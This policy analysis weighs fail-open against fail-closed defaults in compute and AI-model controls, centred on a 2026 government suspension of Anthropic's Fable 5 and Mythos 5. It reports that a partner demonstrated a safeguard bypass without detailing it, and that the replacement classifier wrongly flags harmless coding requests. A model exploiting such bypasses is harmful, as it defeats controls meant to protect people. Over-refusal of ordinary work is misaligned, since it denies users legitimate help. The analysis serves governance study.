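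Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A plaintiff has reason to overstate harm, and Legion could presumably have used Anthropic's older models in the meantime. But its argument that a company cannot later recover ground lost to competitors is reasonable in a field where new models arrive every few months.

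Most customers had weak contractual protection. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) observes that the 18-day suspension was longer than the short outages for which service agreements typically give credits, but shorter than the kind of failure that might let a customer end the contract. The law firm, which represented Legion, advises customers to negotiate separate terms for government-ordered shutdowns, including notice and help with moving to another model.

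The order also hurt people who protect computer systems. Mythos 5's users were all doing defensive work, and they lost access to it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their larger worry was that AI companies would remove useful abilities from future models to avoid the same treatment. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, and a model that helps them do so can also help attackers.

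Some researchers warned that Chinese developers and government-backed hackers would keep using similar tools while American defenders could not. Anthropic's tests partly support this, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. The tests do not show that anyone in China benefited from the 18-day suspension, and the other American models stayed available to defenders throughout.

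Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. The order also shut out some of the people best able to judge whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic's foreign staff were in a similar position, and Rozenshtein worried that the order might keep away researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic's commercial losses are harder to measure. The order came weeks after the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, so it had good reason to settle quickly. American suppliers in general may have suffered commercially too. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Several other European politicians called for "sovereign AI",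 meaning models and computing power under their own countries' control. Opponents of kill switches on chips had predicted that reaction, but politicians' calls are weaker evidence of commercial harm than lost sales would be, and many of these politicians wanted domestic AI before June.

### What the government feared, and what it got

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The letter did not set out the evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

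David Sacks, formerly the White House official responsible for AI, gave the fullest defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that the administration imposed the export control reluctantly. Officials told Politico that they had first spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

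Anthropic called the bypass minor, and its later tests support that. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and had seen Amazon's findings, also concluded that they concerned defensive work, not mass exploitation. Stamos, who spoke with the technical staff involved, thought the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

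But officials did not have those tests on the Friday evening. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts, so a bypass that unlocked those abilities in a public product would have been dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that some observers who take Anthropic's warnings about its models seriously thought the company might have been reckless to release Fable 5. If officials could not tell whether the flaw was small or large, they had a real argument for suspending access first.

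When Commerce lifted the controls, Lutnick listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick said the work had strengthened "America's leadership in AI", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

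The technical gain looks modest. The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the order had a lasting drawback for users as well as interrupting their access. Anthropic also says that Commerce's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government gained more influence over later releases. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the official route for new models (S&P Global, 2026).

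### Speed against procedure

Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay days earlier, Amodei had called for such a power, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The company warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, AI companies could hardly release new models, since no developer can yet make its safeguards perfect.

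Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the opposing argument that the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards, and that a public procedure would give attackers time to use the flaw. Kessler said Commerce did not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked about making more rules, he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

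This argument is strongest for the first few days. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on Monday 15 June, and after that both sides could examine the evidence together. Mythos 5 took 11 more days to return to selected institutions, and Fable 5 took 16 days to return to the public. The letter had no expiry date, so Commerce never had to justify keeping the order in force. Even the 30-day lapse in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have made no difference, because Commerce reversed its decision in less time.

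On 18 June a bipartisan group of four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks for the evidence behind the order, whether Commerce had tested rival models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. It also asks what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement, and who would decide. A suspended company needs the answers to these last two questions most, because without them it cannot know what to fix.

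The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Another person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both versions are compatible with hours of calls on a Friday, which is very little time to assess a technical claim.

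The lack of a procedure was more damaging because the administration had a separate dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Rozenshtein thought the order was more legally plausible than the blacklisting, but noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. With published criteria, outsiders could have checked whether Commerce was treating Anthropic the same way as its competitors.

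### After the controls were lifted

In its letter of 30 June, Commerce reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Legion had dropped its lawsuit by the end of July because it had regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

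Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. It would give officials and companies a common starting point in the next dispute over a bypass. Anthropic's published commitments do not include checking users' nationality, so a second order with the same wording could well cause another total shutdown.

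Staged release has spread faster than identity checks. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early use. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The executive order disclaims any mandatory licence, but developers may not feel free to decline after Anthropic lost its best product in 90 minutes.

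A staged release harms users less than a recall, because nobody has yet built a business on the new model. But it denies access by default to everyone not on the list, including most foreign customers and small companies, and they may not know how long they will have to wait.

Commerce handled the next large restriction differently. Its November rule on renting advanced chips to companies based in China applied to every supplier, with published limits and 90 days to adjust. The rule also depends on where the customer company is based, which a provider has a much better chance of finding out than a user's nationality.

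## Which default suits which conditions

The seven cases differ widely in what happens when a check gives no answer, so it helps to compare them side by side.

| Case | Why the control cannot tell | Default | Time until work stops | Unit of suspension | Who bears a mistake | What reverses a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | No new licence arrives, for whatever reason | Fails closed after a grace period | Up to one licence length, perhaps a week at full speed | One chip, though its whole training run then halts | The chip's owner and the users of its models | A new licence |
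| NVIDIA virtual GPUs (AI work) | The machine cannot get a licence | Slows to idle after a grace period | 20 minutes after booting, or about 7 days for a machine that holds a licence | One virtual machine | The paying customer | A licence, automatically |
| Chip Security Act | The chip is silent or slow to reply | Fails open | No automatic stop, and officials may need months | None, though a blacklisting covers a whole company | An honest company under investigation, or export policy if smugglers go unnoticed | Officials drop the case |
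| FlexHEG rules | The signatories disagree about the next rules | Fails closed at expiry, unless a smaller group may extend the old rules | One to three months | Every chip under the rules | All owners and their users | Enough signatures |
| Cloud identity rule (2024 proposal) | The provider cannot verify the customer | Each provider chooses | Whatever date the provider sets | One account, or all of a reseller's accounts | The customer, and sometimes the reseller's other customers | Proof that satisfies the provider |
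| Google Cloud outage | The program that checks permission crashed | Refused new requests and left running machines alone | Seconds | Whole regions, all over the world | Customers, nearly all of them lawful | Engineers switched off the faulty check |
| Fable 5 order | Anthropic could not tell its users' nationality | Anthropic stopped everyone | The same evening | Two models, for all customers | Lawful users, including all the Americans | A letter from Commerce, after 18 days |

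Only NVIDIA, Google Cloud and Anthropic run controls that have cut off real users. The other rows describe designs and drafts, which may work less well in practice.

In all seven cases, a missing answer looks much the same whether or not the user is honest, and the people who lose most from a false suspension did not choose the default. The cases differ most in how quickly and widely access stops. The stops at Google Cloud and Anthropic were among the fastest and widest, and neither followed a plan made for that situation. A suspension can be reversed quickly if a machine only needs a new licence, but reversal is slow when someone with legal or political concerns has to change their mind.

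### When a stop costs less than waiting

Suppose an authoriser doubts one workload. It can stop the workload now, or let it run until somebody settles the doubt. The choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the probability that the workload is unauthorised
- H, the harm per hour that it does if it is unauthorised
- D, the hourly loss from stopping a lawful workload
- R, the one-off cost of restarting it
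- t, the number of hours until somebody settles the doubt
- N, the number of other lawful workloads, each with the same costs, that would stop with it

Letting the workload run has an expected cost of pHt. If the authoriser stops it, each of the N others loses Dt + R for certain. The doubtful workload adds the same loss only if it is lawful, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of stopping is therefore (N + 1 − p)(Dt + R). Setting the two costs against each other and rearranging gives the rule: suspend if

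p > (1 + N)(Dt + R) / (Ht + Dt + R).

Suppose permission is in doubt for 24 hours, with D = $2,500 an hour (about the rent of 1,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each), R = $10,000 and H = $100,000 an hour. A false suspension then costs $70,000 and a missed violation costs $2.4 million. With N = 0, the threshold is 70,000 / 2,470,000, or 2.8%, so an authoriser who thinks there is a 5% chance that the workload is unauthorised should stop it.

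If 19 lawful workloads would stop too, the threshold rises to 57%. With 35 or more, it passes 100%, so a stop does more damage than it prevents even if the authoriser is certain of the violation. Suspending fewer workloads at a time can therefore improve a control more than gathering better evidence about the suspect.

The length of the doubt affects the threshold mostly when the doubt is short. For a one-hour doubt about a single workload, restarting accounts for most of the loss from suspending, and the threshold is 11%. For a month-long doubt, the threshold is just over 2.4%.

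These figures are illustrative, and H is the hardest to estimate. An owner can look up rent and restart costs, but nobody has good data on the hourly harm from an unauthorised training run. The threshold in the example is 23% if H is $10,000 and 0.3% if H is $1 million. Two officials who agree about all the evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about H.

Rough numbers are enough to settle some cases. Suppose an unlicensed virtual workstation costs NVIDIA $1 an hour in fees, while an idle one costs the customer $50 an hour in an engineer's time. If restarting is free, the threshold for suspending is a 50/51, or 98%, probability that the workstation is unlicensed. NVIDIA's warnings and free first minutes make sense with these costs.

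On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud was refusing requests that were nearly all authorised. If one in a thousand was unauthorised, refusing them all would have been right only if allowing an unauthorised request did, on average, about a thousand times as much harm as refusing an authorised one. That could be true of requests to read hospital files, but it is hardly true of requests that take a customer slightly over a quota.

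The better default is less obvious for the Chip Security Act. If 1% of exported chips are diverted and 1% of the lawful ones are silent, a silent chip has about an even chance of being a diverted one. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and costs $10 to restart, wrongly suspending it for a day costs $70. Stopping a silent chip is then worthwhile if a diverted chip does more than about $3 of harm an hour, which is little more than its rent. Suspending lawful chips that are sitting in warehouses would cost nothing. The case for letting silent chips run has to rest on the drawbacks of building a switch, such as lost sales and the risk that an attacker uses it, which a comparison of costs in a single incident leaves out.

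The rule also assumes that whoever decides counts everyone's losses, and Anthropic had little reason to do so. If a provider counts all of H but only a tenth of D and R, its threshold in the example falls from 2.8% to 0.3%.

### Where the rule breaks down

Multiplying H by t assumes that harm builds up steadily and ends when the computation stops. But the harm from a forbidden training run may come almost entirely at the end, when the developer can copy the finished model. Suppose the finished model would do $1 billion of harm. If the run will finish within the 24 hours it takes to settle the doubt, $1 billion replaces Ht and the threshold falls to 0.007%, or about one in 14,000. If the run has 60 days left, another day of training will not finish the model, so the authoriser can let the run continue while it investigates, provided it can still stop the run later. A partly trained model is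 already useful, however, so some of the harm may come before the run ends. A control that measures how much computation a run has done could therefore become stricter as the run nears completion, but most of the designs in the table apply the same rule throughout.

The rule also treats p as fixed, but p can depend on the default. If chips stop whenever the authoriser is unreachable, evaders gain nothing by cutting the connection, so almost every outage is an accident, p is tiny, and the rule seems to favour letting chips run. Once the authoriser lets them run, evaders start cutting their connections and p rises. An authoriser should therefore use the value of p it expects after evaders have adapted to the new default. Browser makers had this problem with certificates, while Google's quotas mostly avoid it.

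Opponents can influence N as well. Since a larger N raises the threshold, a developer with something to hide has a reason to be grouped with as many lawful customers as possible, for example by buying through a popular reseller. In the example, the rule would never suspend a developer with 35 innocent neighbours. Giving each customer a separate sub-account removes this protection.

The third difficulty is that a signatory to the FlexHEG rules can threaten to withhold its signature when every chip is about to stop. Giving in usually does less harm than the stoppage, so conceding makes sense if that dispute is considered alone. But a signatory that wins concessions this way will probably try again. The other signatories do better to remove the threat beforehand by letting a smaller group extend the old rules.

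Aarne and Petrie consider letting rival blocs build each other's protective casings, since each bloc would want a casing the other could not bypass. They advise against doing this with the processor that checks the rules, because the bloc that designed it could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

### Published guidance

Security guidance covers parts of this choice, though mostly without numbers. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk*, a set of notes on a security textbook, says the choice depends on whether there is an adversary, such as a burglar who cuts the power to an electronic lock. This is a good first question, but the harm from a false suspension also matters. For example, a lock that keeps burglars out can trap people in a fire.

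The Coder Cafe's *Fail Open vs. Fail Closed*, from a Google engineer's newsletter, frames the choice as one between availability and control. The engineer works on a system that decides whether disruptive operations, such as rebooting a machine, may go ahead. If the system can't reach something it needs for the decision, it refuses the operation. Refusing a reboot does little harm, because the machine carries on with its work. Failing closed can therefore keep computations running when permission is required to interrupt them. An authoriser could likewise require a positive answer before it suspends anyone.

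Google's handbook advises organisations to set their minimum security before pursuing reliability, and to decide in advance what to switch off first. Engineers would rank features by importance and cost, and drop the least important when a system is in trouble. Gmail, for example, has a plain mode without search suggestions or elaborate styling that still lets people open their mail. If a network failure left a region short of bandwidth, Google might give even this mode lower priority so that security monitoring could continue. A cloud provider could similarly rank its customers' AI workloads before it has to suspend any.

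The handbook also has advice on how much to suspend at once. Google runs a separate copy of its job control system in each location, and machines accept jobs only from their local copy, so an attacker who takes over one copy can't start jobs elsewhere. The engineers also recommend giving each web server its own certificate, or one shared only within its location, so that after a break-in at one data centre they can revoke only the affected certificates. The equivalent for licensed chips would be separate keys for separate regions, which is close to Petrie's idea of different keys for different batches. Very small compartments take more work, because somebody has to maintain all the boundaries between them.

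The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the American government's main catalogue of computer safeguards, has different entries for different kinds of failure. If a firewall or another device at the edge of a network fails, the failure must not let information in or out without authorisation, so the device has to fail closed. For other failures, the organisation chooses a known state for the system to fail into and preserves enough information to restart with less disruption, as a checkpoint does for a training run.

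NIST covers lost communication, the most common problem for licensed chips, in a separate entry on fail-safe procedures. Organisations must list the failures they expect and the steps to take for each, which may include restarting the system, shutting down processes, calling a designated person, or doing nothing. Another entry covers automatic shutdown after a detected security violation, and there NIST asks organisations to consider whether shutting down conflicts with keeping essential work going. NIST thus treats the loss of a signal separately from evidence of wrongdoing, whereas licensed chips respond to both in the same way.

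Many entries in NIST's catalogue leave the hard part blank, and each organisation fills in its own failures, states and procedures. This suits a catalogue that has to serve both a tax office and an air traffic control centre. Two agencies can therefore follow the same entry and choose opposite defaults.

Two recent papers on compute governance come closer to giving a criterion. O'Gara and colleagues would consider offline licensing when the risks of AI development warrant it or when dealing with less trusted actors. In the rule's terms, that means a high H or a high p. Their condition omits D and N, but they recommend elsewhere that such mechanisms be limited to the riskiest hardware, which keeps N low.

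Koopmanschap and Barten set a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible. Above it, they adopt the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty that unverified hardware stays off, which amounts to suspending even when p is close to zero. The rule is consistent if the feared harm is a catastrophe, since a large enough H makes almost any doubt sufficient to suspend. It also makes a stoppage likely wherever verification is weak. Better verification lowers p for lawful users and shortens t for everyone, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that methods which reliably verify permitted work, and so let it continue, would make such an agreement easier to adopt.

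Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter form of failing closed, for blocs that do not trust each other's engineers. Each bloc would supply its own security processor, both processors would check everything, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither bloc could then hide a forbidden computation from the other. But a fault in either processor would lock the device. If each processor caused a false stop on one chip in 100,000 per day, a 10,000-chip training run would have an 18% chance of a false stop on a given day, compared with 9.5% with one processor per chip.

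### Testing the mixed designs

**A limited grace period** works best when doubts are resolved quickly for lawful workloads but slowly for unauthorised ones. Suppose 1,000 checks return no answer, each for a different workload with the costs in the example. Ten of the workloads are unauthorised, and an investigator needs 24 hours to find out which. Of the 990 lawful workloads, 891 get an answer after two hours and the other 99 after 24.

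| Default | Harm from missed violations | Loss from false suspensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let all run until somebody settles the doubt | $24.0 million | none | $24.0 million |
| Stop all at once | none | $20.3 million | $20.3 million |
| Stop after two hours | $2.0 million | $6.4 million | $8.4 million |

Waiting helps because it gives the authoriser information. At the start, only 1% of the doubtful workloads are unauthorised. After two hours, 10 of the remaining 109 are unauthorised, or 9%, which is well above the threshold. The advantage disappears if the harm can be done in less than two hours, or if an evader can get a new grace period by restarting, as is possible on NVIDIA's virtual machines.

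**Refusing new work while running work continues** means using a different R for new and running jobs. Delaying a job that has not started loses only time, so R is zero and the threshold is 2.4% however long the doubt lasts. For a running job, the threshold is 11% if the doubt lasts an hour and 2.8% if it lasts a day. The distinction therefore helps in short outages but makes almost no difference in long ones. In a dispute of several weeks it could be harmful, since it protects the training runs that are closest to finishing. It makes more sense for software that controls machinery, where R can be very large, as it was for the Finnish heating system.

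**Throttling** is useful in fewer cases than its mildness suggests. If harm and useful work are both proportional to speed, slowing a chip to a tenth prevents nine tenths of the harm, but a lawful user still loses nine tenths of D and gains over a full stop mainly by avoiding R. In the 24-hour example, throttling beats both full speed and a stop only when p is between 2.4% and 6.3%. The range widens if the first tenth of the speed is worth more than any later tenth, as it may be for a deployed model that answers urgent questions first. If a tenth of the speed preserves half of the value, throttling is the best choice from 1.4% to 14%. This assumes that the harm still falls to a tenth, which is doubtful if a single answer could be dangerous.

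**A protected minimum of computation** lowers N. Suppose 17 of the 19 neighbouring workloads in the example can continue under the minimum because they are small enough or use a model that the authorisers have already approved. A stop then affects two of them instead of 19, and the threshold drops from 57% to 8.5%. The minimum therefore protects users and also lets the authoriser act on weaker evidence. NIST lists a comparable arrangement, a safe mode in which a system runs only selected functions, and suggests it for critical operations such as spaceflight and nuclear power plants. However, anyone who finds a harmful use for the minimum can continue that use through every suspension. An authoriser that can revise the minimum can prevent this, but it can also remove the minimum altogether.

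Development and critical services need separate defaults because D differs so much between them. Suppose a hospital group would lose $50,000 an hour without its AI system. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold for stopping it is 34%. If the group only runs a finished and tested model, so that misuse does $10,000 of harm an hour, the threshold is 83%. For a new training run it is 2.4%, so a single default would be wrong for at least one of the three.

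Critical services are hard to distinguish from AI development, since a developer can call anything a critical service. Registering them in advance would help, because an authoriser has more time to check a hospital's papers before an emergency than during one. Registration also has to limit what the registered chips may be used for. Otherwise developers would be tempted to use a hospital's account for research on new models.

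**An automatic hold that lapses unless a person confirms it** puts the burden of acting on the authoriser. If nobody acts, the user regains access, whereas under a grace period the user would lose it. A 24-hour hold costs a lawful user $70,000 in the example, and is worth imposing whenever p exceeds 2.8% and somebody can settle the doubt in that time.

Commerce's letter in the Fable 5 case arrived on a Friday evening, so a 72-hour hold like this would have run until Monday evening. By then, Anthropic's staff had met Commerce officials. Commerce would then have had to confirm the order, and could have been asked for its reasons, instead of leaving it in force for 18 days without an expiry date. Scher and colleagues' emergency limits lapse after 30 days, which is too long to help a company with customers to serve.

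Temporary holds work poorly when there are too few reviewers. If a control triggers 1,000 holds a day and its staff can examine 50, the other 950 lapse unexamined. An evader can try to trigger so many false holds that its own lapses unexamined too. Google's engineers want to cap automatic changes and keep automation away from the tools that staff need to repair a failure. For a compute control, this means that a hold must never lock out the people who can lift it.

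### Matching defaults to conditions

If the user can't make the check fail and the authoriser can collect what it is owed afterwards, a control should let work continue. If the user controls the connection and the harm is hard to undo, it should stop, after a grace period that is short compared with the time the harm needs. More specifically:

- When a missed violation costs only a fee, warn the user first and then slow the work down, as NVIDIA does with its virtual GPUs.
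- When a shared server fails and nearly every request is lawful, let quota checks fail open and reuse recent answers for permission checks, as Google recommends after its own outage in 2025. New requests for sensitive data or very large clusters should wait.
- When the owner can block the check and the harm takes weeks, use licences that expire, and renew them early so that ordinary outages stop nobody. Petrie's chips with seven-day licences fit this description, except near the end of a forbidden run.
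- When silence is often innocent and nobody has built a trustworthy switch, let the chip run and send an inspector, as under the Chip Security Act. Response times of months undo much of the benefit.
- When a cloud customer is unidentified, refuse large clusters before the work starts, and allow a small amount of computation in the meantime. For an existing customer, suspend the AI chips and leave the rest of the account alone.
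- When several states must agree, let a majority extend the old rules, and keep approved models running if the talks fail. Requiring every signature for an extension of the FlexHEG rules would let one state stop everyone.
- When a government suspects a serious flaw in a model that people already use, a stop of a few days is defensible. It should lapse unless an official confirms it and states what would end it, which the order on Fable 5 did not do.
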